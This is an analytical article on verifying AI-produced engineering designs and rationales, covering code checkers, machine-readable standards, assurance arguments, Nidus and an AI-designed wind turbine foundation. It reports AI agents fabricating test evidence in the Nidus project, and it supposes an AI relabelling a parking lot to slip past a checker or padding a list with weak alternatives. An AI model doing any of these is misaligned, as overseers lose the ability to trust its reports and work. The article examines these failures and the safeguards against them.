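With thousands of rules, even a small share of faulty checkers would produce many wrong verdicts. The results support using such programs to find problems before submission, but not yet treating a PASS as legal approval. Anand and colleagues describe ARCHER as a collaboration between people and agents, not a fully autonomous system.

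### Other ways to divide the work

In *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025), Wan, Xu and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory use language models to extract facts from building files and pass them to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's software for checking compliance with energy codes. This avoids having AI write any rules. When asked about the lighting allowance for a 500 m² bank, the system converted the area to square feet, called COMcheck and returned 3,019 watts.

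The language model still has to supply the right facts, and even a unit conversion can lead to a wrong result. One version of the energy standard sets a limit of 25,000 square feet, or about 2,323 m², but the metric version sets it at 2,300 m². A building of 2,310 m² is therefore above the metric limit but, at about 24,865 square feet, below the limit in square feet.

Other researchers use language models to work through a rule each time someone asks a question. *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to fire safety codes. To check a room's exits, the system has to find the building's use, look up how much floor area the code allows per person, calculate how many people the room can hold, and then work out the number and width of doors. It answered 84.3% of 679 expert-verified queries correctly. This approach is more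 flexible than a fixed program, but an engineer can't test the reasoning once and then reuse it.

Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, give the AI a smaller job than ARCHER does. Their model writes only an outline of the program, and experts and programmers fill in the details, because a model that writes the whole program is more likely to invent plausible but incorrect code. They had 732 pairs of regulations and program outlines from a real project in Singapore, and used 664 for training and 68 for testing. Some of the outlines contain as many as 80 functions, so a single piece of regulation can require a lot of programming.

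The best evidence from practice comes from a system that checks documents rather than models of buildings. *From Retrieval to Verification* reports a pilot on ten live electrical and mechanical projects. Contractors submit data sheets, test results and certificates for the materials they want to use. The system splits each submission into separate claims, checks them against the project's rules, and gives a verdict of pass, fail or query with the supporting evidence. An engineer makes the final decision.

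Over 63 submissions, the average review time fell from 52.5 minutes to 15.3, a total saving of about 39 hours. Engineers overrode 12% of the verdicts. Some of the other 88% may have been wrong, since an engineer who sees a verdict before reviewing the evidence may accept a mistake. A more reliable test would have a second engineer review some of the submissions without seeing the system's verdicts.

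### Checking the design instead of the rationale

A checker that reads a BIM doesn't need the designer's explanation to determine, for example, whether a parking lot is wide enough. Likewise, if a program can establish that an AI-generated design meets a clause, the reviewer doesn't have to find out whether the AI's calculations were right, whether it cited the clause accurately, or whether its written reasons were the real ones.

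Checking the design directly also makes omissions easier to catch. The rationale for the 6 m beam left out buckling, but a checker for the buckling clause would examine every beam in the model, whether or not the designer had thought about buckling. This works only if someone has written that checker, and a report full of PASS verdicts can lead readers to think the software covers every clause of the code.

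A direct check is enough when a clause sets a measurable limit, the model contains the necessary facts, and the regulator has settled how to measure them. A written rationale would add little for a rule about door heights or parking lots. The beam is harder to check because the model may show a slab resting on the top flange without showing whether anything fixes the two together. The checker would then have to return ALERT or MANUAL_CHECK, and the engineer would want to read why the designer believes the flange can't move.

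Building models often lack facts, but false facts are more dangerous. The motorcycle checker returns ALERT if a lot has no recorded use. If the recorded use is "EV", for electric vehicles, the checker returns NA without measuring the lot. A designer could exempt an undersized lot by changing one word. An AI system that revises a design until the checker reports no problems might make the same change without anyone intending to cheat. Reviewers should check facts that exempt a design from a rule as carefully as they check its measurements.

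Many fire codes contain performance-based clauses, which require a result and leave the method to the designer. Such a clause might require that everyone can leave a building before smoke blocks the exits. To show that a design meets it, the designer has to choose where the fire starts, how fast it grows and how quickly people walk, then run a simulation. These choices don't appear in the drawings, so a reviewer has to check the rationale to judge whether they are reasonable. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research that found that encoding performance-based rules often requires manual work.

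Even a rule that looks geometric may have a purpose that measurement can't fully capture. A minimum corridor width, for example, is meant to ensure that people can get through. A program can measure distances between surfaces, but designers can arrange and model a corridor in endless ways, and any fixed procedure will fail on some of them. Anand and colleagues argue that extending the program to cover one more layout still leaves others it can't handle. They therefore regard MANUAL_CHECK as a legitimate result and don't try to eliminate it.

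A PASS also doesn't show why the designer chose this design over others that would have passed. People who later alter the building will need to know why. If the designer made a corridor wider than the code requires so that hospital beds could turn, an architect who has only the checker's report might narrow it to the legal minimum.

### Who may publish and approve an executable rule

Every checker contains somebody's interpretation of the law. If an authority relies on the checker, designers will follow that interpretation even where the published text allows another. In Singapore, the published text has so far taken precedence. The CORENET X code of practice refers readers to the relevant acts, codes and regulations for a project's requirements, and according to the Model Checker guidance, designers should review and confirm compliance themselves when the tool reports a problem.

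Private companies write some of these checkers. Solibri, which sells software for checking building models, and its partner AcePLP developed one with BCA for Singapore's Code on Accessibility 2025. According to DailyCADCAM, a public trial ran from November 2025 to May 2026, and the checker's results cite the relevant clauses. These citations help a designer correct a model, but they don't show how the program measured the model. Anand and colleagues object to proprietary checkers for this reason, and have promised to release ARCHER's code and data when the paper is published.

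Copyright may limit who can build a checker, because private bodies write and sell many of the standards that laws incorporate. In the United States, the standards publisher ASTM sued UpCodes, a company that puts such standards online for free. The US Copyright Office's summary of the appeal, *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), reports that the court refused to order UpCodes to remove ten standards while the case continues. The court thought UpCodes would probably succeed with a fair use defence, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, because it was giving the public access to the law. The ruling is preliminary, and the court had too little information to judge the harm to ASTM's sales. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court misread a Supreme Court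 precedent.

The case concerns exact copies of standards that have become law. It doesn't settle whether a company may sell a program based on a standard, or copy a newer edition that no law has adopted. ASTM has updated nine of the ten standards in the dispute.

The standards bodies are also producing machine-readable versions of their standards, under the name SMART. In Europe, working groups began drafting in this form in January 2025, and CEN and CENELEC's *Transforming European Standards with SMART* (2026) announced in March 2026 that they could now publish the results. The working groups tag each passage by type, such as requirement, permission or example. Software can then extract every requirement from a standard, but someone still has to write the code that measures a parking lot. CEN and CENELEC's *SMART Standards* says the project also excludes harmonised standards for now. Manufacturers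 use these to show compliance with European Union law, so the project does not yet cover some of the standards with the most legal weight.

In DKE's interview *SMART Solutions for Standards* (May 2026), the director of a joint ISO and IEC programme describes standards as moving from documents that people read to data that systems execute. He planned to present the first tangible outcomes in Hamburg that November. IEC/ISO's *Terms and Conditions of access to the SMART core ontology* (December 2024) allow members to use the underlying vocabulary only for testing. They prohibit commercial use and derivative works, so a company couldn't sell a checker built on the vocabulary. Anyone who develops something with it must offer the result to IEC/ISO.

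There is a good argument for standards bodies publishing the official version. Breiner, Collard and colleagues (2025), in *Smart development for smart standards*, expect three engineers who formalize the same definition to choose three different names for a maximum temperature, such as "T_max", "Tmax" and "max_temp". Their programs then couldn't exchange data without extra work. One official version would prevent this and spread the cost of maintaining it.

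But Breiner and colleagues, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warn against formalizing too much. Engineers now use common sense to resolve small conflicts between standards, and software that applies the standards directly won't do that. The researchers recommend formalizing only the parts that are clear and stable. In a standard for flow meters, for example, the list of operating conditions is easy to turn into a data structure. A requirement that nobody can bypass the meter in normal use is much harder to formalize, because it depends on how the pipes around the meter are laid out.

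Publication doesn't settle who approves each rule for use. For mechanical drawings, *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) proposes letting a language model suggest formal rules but running only approved ones, in a separate program that records their versions. An authorized engineer then releases the result. Chen and Cheng have tested only a few small cases by hand, and they caution that rules developed for buildings can't simply be reused for machine parts, which have their own tolerances, exceptions and editions of standards.

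A regulator that adopted ARCHER's method could approve the interpretation and the labelled models as well as the code. It could publish some of the labelled models and let companies write their own checkers, as long as each checker reproduced the official verdicts. It would need to keep the other models secret, because companies could otherwise tune their checkers to the published ones. It would also have to add models whenever a real building included a case, like the sloping parking lot, that the existing ones didn't cover.

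## Rationales written as structured arguments, with a list of what people must still check

A program can apply a rule about the width of a parking lot, but it can't decide whether a beam's durability is "adequate" or whether an evacuation simulation rests on sensible assumptions. Several industries handle such requirements with assurance cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence. Petrochemical facilities, for example, must submit a safety assurance case to their regulator (Sujan, 2016). An AI system could write its design rationale in the same form. Software would then check the parts it can, and an engineer would get a list of the rest.

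### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in England, defines six main elements:

- A goal is a claim.
- A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one.
- A solution is a reference to evidence, such as a test report.
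- A context gives information needed to interpret a claim, such as where the system will operate.
- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A justification explains why the author considers a goal or strategy acceptable.

The author puts the main claim at the top and divides it into smaller goals until evidence directly supports each one. For the 6 m beam, the top goal would be that the beam conforms to Eurocode 3. The strategy might be to go through each applicable clause, assuming that the list of clauses is complete. The author could still leave out buckling, but a reviewer who saw the assumption would have a reason to ask for the list.

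SCSC warns that writing an argument in GSN does not prove it true. Software can find some structural faults, such as a claim with no support or one that indirectly supports itself. Reviewers then need to look for facts that would defeat the argument, which takes knowledge of the subject. In SCSC's example, a vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, so the driver seems to be breaking the speed limit. That conclusion no longer follows if the vehicle is on a private road.

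### Abductive vibe coding

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes vibe coding as a practice in which a developer explains in ordinary language what a program should do, a language model writes it, and the developer accepts it with little or no review. The developer could ask for an explanation of why the program is adequate, but would have to check the explanation by hand. A reviewer may also be inclined to accept a weak explanation, because rejecting it could mean having to program. Software can check a formal proof, but the proof needs formally stated requirements, and many requirements are hard to state that way.

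Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026), in *Abductive Vibe Coding*, propose something between the two. The method is abductive because the AI suggests hypotheses that, if true, would show that its program is adequate. The three researchers, from the University of Toronto, treat the AI as entirely untrustworthy, so none of its claims counts as true until something else supports it. The method has four steps:

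1. The AI starts with the claim that the program meets its specification. It divides this into subclaims, and keeps dividing them until the remaining claims seem precise enough to check directly.
2. An SMT solver tests whether each set of subclaims entails the claim above it: (C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → C.
3. Other tools test the lowest claims where they can, for instance by analysing the program's code.
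4. Anything that fails a test, or that no tool can test, goes on a checklist for the engineer.

If everything on the checklist is true, the program meets its specification. An engineer who doubts one item can follow the argument upwards to see which conclusions depend on it.

### A program that looks for money laundering

Murphy and colleagues illustrate the method with Alice, a developer who wants a program to find suspicious accounts at a financial firm. She has three requirements:

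1. The program returns an integer risk score, a decision (flag, review or ok) and a list of reasons.
2. Its logic follows good practice in preventing money laundering.
3. The reasons are neither speculative nor accusatory.

The AI's program adds 6 points for transactions involving high-risk countries. It adds 3 points each for repeated large transactions, a new account and earlier alerts, and 1 point each for a busy account and a cash-intensive customer. It then subtracts up to 4 points for mitigating factors. It flags accounts that score at least 8 and sends those between 4 and 8 for review. A two-month-old account with a transaction in a high-risk country scores 6 + 3 = 9, so the program flags it. With the full 4 points of mitigation, the score drops to 5 and the account goes to review.

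The table shows who or what would check the main claims in the rationale.

| Claim | Checked by |
|---|---|
| The three formal requirements together make up the formal specification | Solver |
| If every reason is one of seven fixed sentences, and none of the seven is speculative or accusatory, then no reason is | Solver |
| The output has the right structure | Code analysis |
| A higher score never gives a milder decision, and equal scores give the same one | Code analysis |
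| Every reason the program can give is one of the seven sentences | Code analysis |
| The formal specification captures what Alice wanted | Alice |
| Good practice supports the sorting of risk factors into low, medium and high | Alice |
| The weights, thresholds and mitigation limit are appropriate | Alice |
| The program's source of mitigation scores gives appropriate values | Alice |
| The claims about the weights and mitigation are enough to show that the scoring is appropriate | Alice |
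| The claims about the program's logic are enough to show good practice | Alice |
| None of the seven sentences is speculative or accusatory | Alice |

The rationale also has two simpler claims about how the program groups and weights the risk factors. Murphy and colleagues don't assign anyone to check these, but a tool could probably read both from the code.

The method works best on the third requirement. The solver has no definition of "speculative", so the AI uses the word as a label without a meaning. The solver can still prove that if the seven sentences are acceptable, every list of reasons will be too. Alice then only has to read seven sentences, instead of imagining every report the program might produce. One of them is "Documented contextual factors may explain some observed activity", which she might well consider speculative.

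The same approach could help with a standard that requires "reasonable" access for inspecting welds. A program could list the welds and measure the space around each one, and an engineer would judge from the measurements whether the access is reasonable.

The structured argument helps less with the second requirement. The AI divides the claim that the weights and thresholds are appropriate into three subclaims, but one of them mostly restates it in more detail. Alice also has to decide whether the claims about the program's logic are enough to show good practice. The program counts a transaction as large only if it is at least 100,000, so a customer with an old account and no other risk factors could make ten transfers of 99,000 and score 0. The rationale doesn't mention this, so Alice would have to think of it herself.

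Claims that a tool can test also need care, because the tool may test the wrong requirement. Alice asked for an integer score, but the AI's formal specification allows any real number, and the program returns decimals. The program would pass code analysis because its output meets that specification. Alice could catch the mistake only by comparing the specification with her original request.

The claim about scores and decisions may even be false. The program makes its decision before rounding the score to two decimal places. If mitigation left one account with 8 points and another with 7.996, both would show a score of 8.00, but the program would flag only the first. Murphy and colleagues note that static analysis, which examines code without running it, can verify this claim. A thorough analysis should show that it is false, unless mitigation scores cannot have three decimal places.

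Murphy and colleagues propose this method but have not evaluated it. They produced the example with the free version of GPT-5.2 and some manual iteration, and are still building the software to check such rationales. They don't yet know how much human time the method takes or whether engineers without training in formal methods can use it. They think it could extend to other engineering work, such as specifications and models.

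### Enforcing rules as the work proceeds

*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that applies rules while AI agents build software, instead of analysing a rationale for the finished program. The system keeps a project's requirements, architecture, design and evidence in one structured file. When an agent proposes a change to the file, the system tests the change against the encoded obligations and saves it only if it passes.

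One obligation is that every requirement must have a trace link:

t = (r, c, d)

Here r is the requirement, c is the component responsible for it, and d is the relevant part of the design. In Gorinevski's example, an agent adds a requirement without a link and Nidus rejects the change. The agent then links the requirement to a component called "Brain" and a design element called "Verdict", and the change passes. The rule ensures that a link exists, but an agent could satisfy it by naming the wrong component.

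Projects can also import libraries of rules, called guidebooks. One imported rule is:

delivered → has code ∧ has tests ∧ has requirements

The example project's own four rules would have accepted a feature without tests, but the imported rule rejects it. Projects can add to the imported rules but can't remove any. Z3 checks that a library's rules are consistent with one another, and ordinary code tests each change.

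Gorinevski's organization has twelve guidebooks with 128 rules. Seventy-two of the rules cover eight regulatory and standards frameworks, including the EU AI Act and DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. That is an average of nine rules per framework, so passing them can hardly mean that a project meets every requirement of DO-178C.

By the main theorem, if a project's initial state S₀ satisfies its initial rules Π₀ and Nidus accepts n changes, every later state Sᵢ satisfies Πᵢ, the rules in force at that point. Any initial rules marked as immutable are still in force at the end. The proof is short because Nidus saves only states that pass.

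The theorem relies on the rule-checking code being correct, and it covers only rules that someone has encoded. Gorinevski describes the protection as "sound but not complete". For example, Nidus doesn't block a performance loss that no rule covers, or a mistake in the rules.

To look for gaps, Gorinevski tried removing 49 elements from a test project, one at a time. Nidus blocked 32 of the removals, including those of all 11 trace links. It let him remove all five connectors between components, and he later added a rule to prevent this. It also let him remove ten rules, because they weren't marked as immutable in the test project.

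During development, an agent submitted evidence that features had passed their tests when it had never tested them. Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of fabricated evidence. Nidus now accepts evidence only from registered sources and itself computes a digital fingerprint of the test files. It also runs the tests and records the result in a single operation, so an agent can't just enter "passed". These measures wouldn't by themselves stop an agent from writing a test that always passes. They also work only if nobody has tampered with Nidus or the software that runs the tests.

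Reviewers of assurance cases face the same risk, because a solution in GSN is only a reference to evidence. SCSC advises them to confirm that the evidence exists and supports the claim.

The evidence for Nidus comes from Gorinevski's own project. Agents based on Claude, Gemini and Codex built the 100,000-line system under its own rules, and every deployment so far has been inside one organization. A patent application covers part of the system. The experiments show that Nidus can block certain mistakes, but they don't include a comparison with a similar project built without Nidus. Gorinevski lists independent replication as future work.

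*TRACE*, the record format for AI agents described earlier, has a related rule that no lasting change may happen without a record of the reasoning. Nobody can edit a stored record, so corrections become new versions, and an incomplete record never counts as approval. The verdict in a record is only advice, and a person or program with more at stake can refuse a claim that another would accept. The paper illustrates the format with a flood rescue plan but doesn't test whether the format improves decisions.

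### Comparing AI rationales with those of experts

Trace links and subclaims mostly concern whether a design meets its requirements, but Lee's definition of a design rationale also includes the alternatives and trade-offs. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models give the same reasons as experts for decisions about how to organize software. Its 100 decisions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, where developers share and discuss code.

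The researchers gave five models each problem and its decision, and asked for the rationale. They tried a plain request, a step-by-step prompt that asked for advantages and disadvantages, and a team of five AI agents. Precision is the share of the model's arguments that the experts also gave, and recall is the share of the experts' arguments that the model also gave.

| Method | Arguments per rationale | Precision | Recall | Misleading arguments |
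|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.55 | 0.278 | 0.627 | 3.24% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 5.77 | 0.237 | 0.684 | 2.33% |
| Team of agents | 5.31 | 0.267 | 0.715 | 1.59% |

Precision is low mainly because the models gave more arguments than the experts, who averaged 1.98. The plain request averaged 4.55, so its precision would have been only 0.44 (1.98 / 4.55) even if it had produced every expert argument. Zhou and colleagues judged 64% to 69% of the models' arguments, depending on the method, to be correct and helpful even though the experts hadn't given them.

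The recall figures show that even models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could supply most of the reasons that experts gave. But the models were given the decision, so the study tested how well they could justify a choice rather than make one. The experts' posts are also an imperfect reference, because people answering questions online don't need to list every reason. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is usually no definitive rationale for a decision. An argument that matches the expert's is plausible, but both could be wrong.

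### Checking trade-offs and rejected alternatives

Some claims about trade-offs are easy to test. For a decision to run parts of a program in separate processes, GPT-3.5, given the plain request, argued that this would use the computer's resources more efficiently. It overlooked the extra work of converting data so that the processes could exchange it, but included this when the step-by-step prompt asked for disadvantages. An engineer could check the efficiency claim by building both versions and timing them. Only 16% of the rationales from plain requests discussed any weaknesses, so anyone who wants to review a trade-off should ask for weaknesses explicitly.

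Other trade-offs combine facts with preferences. Suppose the rationale for a floor with 200 beams, each 6 m long, claims that a deeper section would have saved 5 kg of steel per metre but lowered the ceiling by 50 mm. A program can look up both sections in the manufacturer's catalogue and confirm the saving:

5 × 6 × 200 = 6,000 kg

A solver can also check whether the deeper beam would have met the same clauses. If the lower ceiling would have broken a headroom rule, that alone justifies rejecting the deeper beam. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether 50 mm of headroom is worth 6 tonnes of steel. The solver can't make that choice, but the rationale can record who made it so that a reviewer can ask them.

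Checking whether the AI system left out a better alternative is harder. The system could list three poor options to make its own choice look good, and every criticism of them could be true. A reviewer could ask another engineer, or a separate AI system, to propose alternatives before seeing the list. This could reveal a better option, but it wouldn't show whether the first system had considered it.

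A poor reason for rejecting an alternative often doesn't affect whether the chosen design conforms to a standard, because most clauses don't require the best possible design. But British safety law often requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the reasons for rejecting a safer design can affect whether the chosen one is acceptable.

### Whether a long checklist gets a real review

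Alice must check at least seven items in her program of about 60 lines. At the same rate, a program the size of Nidus would have more than 10,000 items to check. The rate would probably be lower in a larger program, since one judgment could cover many lines, but the list would still be long. Code review is already failing to keep up with AI-written code, according to an industry study cited in *AfterVibe* (2026).

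A well-known failure of this kind involved the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft. In 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe during a flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft's safety case had missed obvious risks. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated, yet the safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session. He found that the official team responsible for the aircraft had failed to read the manufacturer's reports carefully.

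Haddon-Cave has also seen GSN drawings that were "yards long", and warns that there is "a false comfort in complexity". He criticized safety cases for giving minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. A checklist can have the same fault. Alice's list has one item for the wording of seven sentences and one for the thresholds that determine which accounts the firm investigates. The structure of the argument shows which conclusions depend on each item, but someone still has to decide which conclusions matter most and order the list accordingly.

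Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA and concluded that none had shown these uses to be effective. Some had only tested whether models knew the notation used for such arguments. Others had compared model output with small published examples that the models might have seen in training.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but Graydon and Lehman were mainly concerned about people. Supervising an argument is a different task from writing one, and they found that nobody knew how well people do it. They also suggested comparing AI-written arguments with an alternative, in which human authors write the arguments with a checklist of common objections.

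A firm could measure how carefully its engineers review a checklist by adding a few false items, much as Gull and colleagues planted errors in their engineering problems. The more of these the engineers accepted, the less the firm could trust their approval of the other items. This test wouldn't reveal what the list had left out, such as the transfers of 99,000. To find those omissions, a second reviewer could use the guidance on money laundering to list what the program ought to catch before looking at the AI's rationale.

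## A floating wind turbine foundation designed by AI and reviewed by a classification society

An outside reviewer can ask about things no checklist mentions. In 2026, the China Classification Society (CCS) put three rounds of questions to a team whose AI system had designed a floating foundation for a 20 MW wind turbine, then approved the concept. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), most of them at Zhejiang University, describe the system, The AI Engineer, in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*.

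They regard the approval as proof that the system can produce certifiable designs and that its internal scoring predicts what a classification society will accept. The approval is good evidence that this concept is feasible, but much weaker evidence that the scoring predicts acceptance.

### What the approval covers

CCS granted an Approval in Principle, which applies to a concept or preliminary design. Other societies offer the same service. According to Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle*, the certificate confirms that a design has no conceptual issues with the regulatory requirements, but it is "not a guarantee" of later approval. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2023) describes the approval as confirmation that a concept complies with the intent of the rules, subject to conditions that the designer has to meet in later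 phases.

The CCS panel received the foundation's design basis (the conditions and requirements the design starts from), layout drawings, and calculations of stability, motion, strength and mooring. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the approval doesn't replace detailed design, inspection during fabrication or final approval. Their system doesn't produce weld maps, inspection schedules or lifting plans for the shipyard, so people still have to produce them.

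Another Chinese project suggests how much work can remain after approval in principle. Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026) reports on a float that Dongfang Electric designed for a 17 MW turbine. CCS approved it in principle in September 2024, but the statement that its detailed design met the rules came only in the summer of 2026. In between, the designers optimized the design several times and simulated fatigue at the most heavily loaded points, such as the base of the tower. The later review also covered the power cable, the mechanical and electrical equipment, firefighting and lifesaving.

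Even full classification shows only that a vessel complies with the classification society's own rules, according to a 2022 guide from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS expressly says that a class certificate is not a warranty of safety or fitness for purpose, partly because the society doesn't control how the owner runs and maintains the vessel between surveys.

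### From a written request to a steel structure

The AI Engineer starts with a request in ordinary language. A language model turns the owner's wishes, the sea conditions and the relevant classification rules into a structured specification. It then calls a series of engineering programs:

1. An optimizer finds a layout by removing material that carries little load and adding material where the load is high. CalculiX, a structural solver, recalculates the forces each time.
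2. Another program scales the layout to the required power. It keeps the vertical dimensions and multiplies the horizontal ones by roughly √(target power / original power). Going from 5 MW to 20 MW, for example, would double them.
3. A second optimizer adjusts the diameters and wall thicknesses for up to 100 rounds, looking for the lightest structure that stays within the limits.
4. Zwind, a program that simulates wind, waves, structure and turbine controls together, tests the result in normal and extreme conditions.
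5. The system produces drawings and a report, and an internal scoring program called the Automated Reviewer grades the design.

The limits come from classification societies' rules. The platform may tilt by 5° on average and 10° at most while the turbine is operating, and no steel member may carry more than its strength allows. For fatigue, the condition is:

D ≤ 1 / DFF

D is the share of a welded joint's fatigue life that the loads use up. DFF is a safety factor, which is 3 in this design, so 25 years of service may use up at most a third of the joint's calculated life.

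The limit on resonance shows how easily a rule can change when it is written as a formula. In words, the structure's natural frequency must stay outside two ranges, one around the frequency at which the rotor turns (1P) and one around the frequency at which its three blades pass the tower (3P). The paper's formula is 1P ≤ f ≤ 3P, which permits a frequency exactly equal to either. The reported design avoids both ranges, so this may just be loose notation. But a program that applied the formula as printed could accept a tower that resonates with its rotor.

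After each phase, the system applies this rule:

If the phase reports a failure, or any result violates a limit: θ ← replan(θ, F), then repeat the phase

θ stands for the settings of the phase, and F for the logs and measurements that came out of it. The replanning function chooses from a fixed list of remedies. If the geometry doesn't divide properly into small elements for analysis, the system rebuilds that part of the mesh. If a solver stops before reaching an answer, it relaxes the tolerance or applies the load in smaller steps. If a member carries 1.05 times its permitted load, the optimizer changes the dimensions.

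The second remedy deserves a reviewer's attention because a looser tolerance, unlike thicker steel, doesn't strengthen the design. It can let a calculation finish with a less accurate answer.

### Three rounds of questions

In the first round, the CCS panel asked about the overall design rationale and basic static performance to establish whether the team had adequately justified the design basis and stability assessments. The second round covered strength, fatigue under combined loads, and code compliance. The third covered the moorings and extreme conditions, including the layout of key components and how loads travel through the structure.

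The team used three kinds of record to answer. Event logs list the programs the system called, the settings it changed and the errors it encountered. Solver input files hold the geometry, loads and settings for each calculation. A manifest lists each file's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one digit in the file changes.

If the panel doubted the fatigue life of a joint, the team could trace the figure in the report back to the solver's output, then to the input file, and finally to the log entry where the system set the thickness of the steel. Yu and colleagues say this tracing made their replies substantially faster, but they give no times and no comparison with a conventional project.

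Records like these are most useful for the second and third rounds. A log can show which sea conditions the system designed for, but when a panel asks whether the design basis is justified, someone has to argue that those were the right conditions.

The team also revised the design during the review, so CCS didn't approve the system's exact original design. The paper's account of the review doesn't separate the system's changes from its developers' changes, or specify whether the published steel and cost figures describe the design before or after the revisions. Revisions are normal at this stage and probably improved the foundation, but they make the certificate weaker evidence that the AI could have reached an acceptable design without help.

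Yu and colleagues want the engineer who submits a design, not the AI system, to remain accountable for it. Their protocol provides for withdrawing the application if a certificate would obscure the AI's role.

### The pass mark of 85

Submitting every candidate to a classification society would cost too much, so the Automated Reviewer determines when the search can stop. It scores five qualities of each design from 0 to 100 and adds the scores using fixed weights. A design passes if its weighted total is at least 85, no individual score is below 60, and it meets all the physical limits. The table applies the weights to two invented designs that meet those limits.

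| Quality | Weight | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.15 | 90 | 100 |
| Steel use | 0.30 | 90 | 60 |
| Cost | 0.25 | 90 | 60 |
| Ease of construction | 0.15 | 90 | 100 |
| Fatigue life | 0.15 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | | 85.5 | 78 |

Design A passes with the lowest permitted fatigue score, while Design B fails with a perfect one because it uses more steel and costs more. An owner might well prefer A, but a classification society has no obvious reason to. Steel and cost make up 55% of the overall score, so it mostly measures whether a design is economical. The physical limits, which the system checks separately, are much more relevant to whether a design conforms.

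Yu and colleagues nevertheless call the score a faithful predictor of regulatory judgment. To support this, they scored 11 real floating wind projects with both the Automated Reviewer and a second method based on rules from DNV, another classification society. The rank correlation between the two was 0.717, where 1 would mean both methods put the projects in the same order. With so few projects, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9.

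The second set of scores also came from the team, not from DNV or CCS. The comparison includes scores for cost, but the three DNV documents deal with loads, stability and the analysis of floating turbines, so it's unclear how the team could have derived cost scores from them.

One of the agreement figures doesn't fit the sample of 11 projects either. The paper reports that the two methods agreed closely on 89% of projects, but 9 out of 11 is 82% and 10 out of 11 is 91%. The figure would fit 8 out of 9 projects, or 49 of the 55 individual scores. The paper may have misdescribed the figure, but it's unclear what the team counted.

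The choice of 85 is a bigger problem because it is the 90th percentile of scores among reference projects that had already passed regulatory review. About nine in ten of these approved projects scored lower, so on the team's own data, a score below 85 doesn't indicate that a classification society would reject the design.

The only external test was the classification society's review of the best candidate, which scored 91 and passed after revisions. One approval at a score well above 85 can't show whether 85 is the right threshold. The team could learn more by scoring designs that a society had rejected or sent back for major changes, and checking whether they scored lower than the approved ones. Until then, 85 is a reasonable target for an economical design, but reaching it shouldn't replace a review.

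### The comparison with TuQiang

Yu and colleagues compare the foundation with TuQiang, a 20 MW floating demonstration unit that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The AI design uses 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for TuQiang, which saves 450 tonnes over the whole foundation. It costs ¥18,197 per kilowatt, compared with ¥19,800 for TuQiang. Both figures are 8.1% lower.

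The two savings match for a simple reason:

19,800 × 255.5 / 278 = 18,197

Reducing TuQiang's cost in proportion to the reduction in steel gives the same cost figure. If the team calculated it this way, the lower cost isn't a separate finding from the lower steel mass. The figure would also be too low if TuQiang's original cost includes the turbine or the power cable, which don't become cheaper when the foundation gets lighter.

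The steel saving is more informative, but it is for a concept design. The system only approximates the limits on what a shipyard can build, so detailed design could add back some of the steel. The system's developers also had an unusually good starting point, because they include TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation, and TuQiang is one of the 11 projects they used to calibrate the scoring. Setting up the tools and the scoring took about three person-months, far less work than TuQiang required, but the developers could learn from TuQiang.

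### Separating decisions from calculations

In The AI Engineer, Zwind both guides the choice of dimensions and tests the result, so an error in Zwind could lead to a weak design and also keep the test from detecting the weakness. Luo and colleagues, whose system designs beams, trusses and frames in concrete and steel, guard against this with the solver comparisons described earlier.

Their second layer of verification checks that the model has supports and loads, then shows the user a drawing of it before the analysis starts. This is meant to catch misreadings, such as a language model taking the length of one span for the length of the whole beam. In the experiments, though, a script answered in place of the user, so the results don't show how many such mistakes people would notice.

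The third layer checks the results against code limits. Six of the 440 runs ended with a design that still broke a limit, and all six were frames. The system can resize a frame's members but not rearrange them. When resizing is not enough, it marks the design as failed and lists the remaining violations for an engineer. Yu and colleagues report several viable candidates besides the one they submitted, but do not give a comparable failure rate.

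Some of the improvement in the designs came from using up spare strength. The average minimum safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7 when the system started correcting its designs. That is still a large margin against the failures the system checks, but not necessarily against others. The models are two-dimensional, so they can't represent a beam twisting sideways, and the limits named in the paper don't include lateral-torsional buckling, so the 6 m beam from the earlier example could pass these checks too.

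The system also cites a clause from the Chinese concrete or steel code for certain violations, which helps an engineer look up the rule. These citations had no detectable effect on how the system corrected the design. When Luo and colleagues removed them in a test on nine cases, every design still complied and the quality scores hardly changed.

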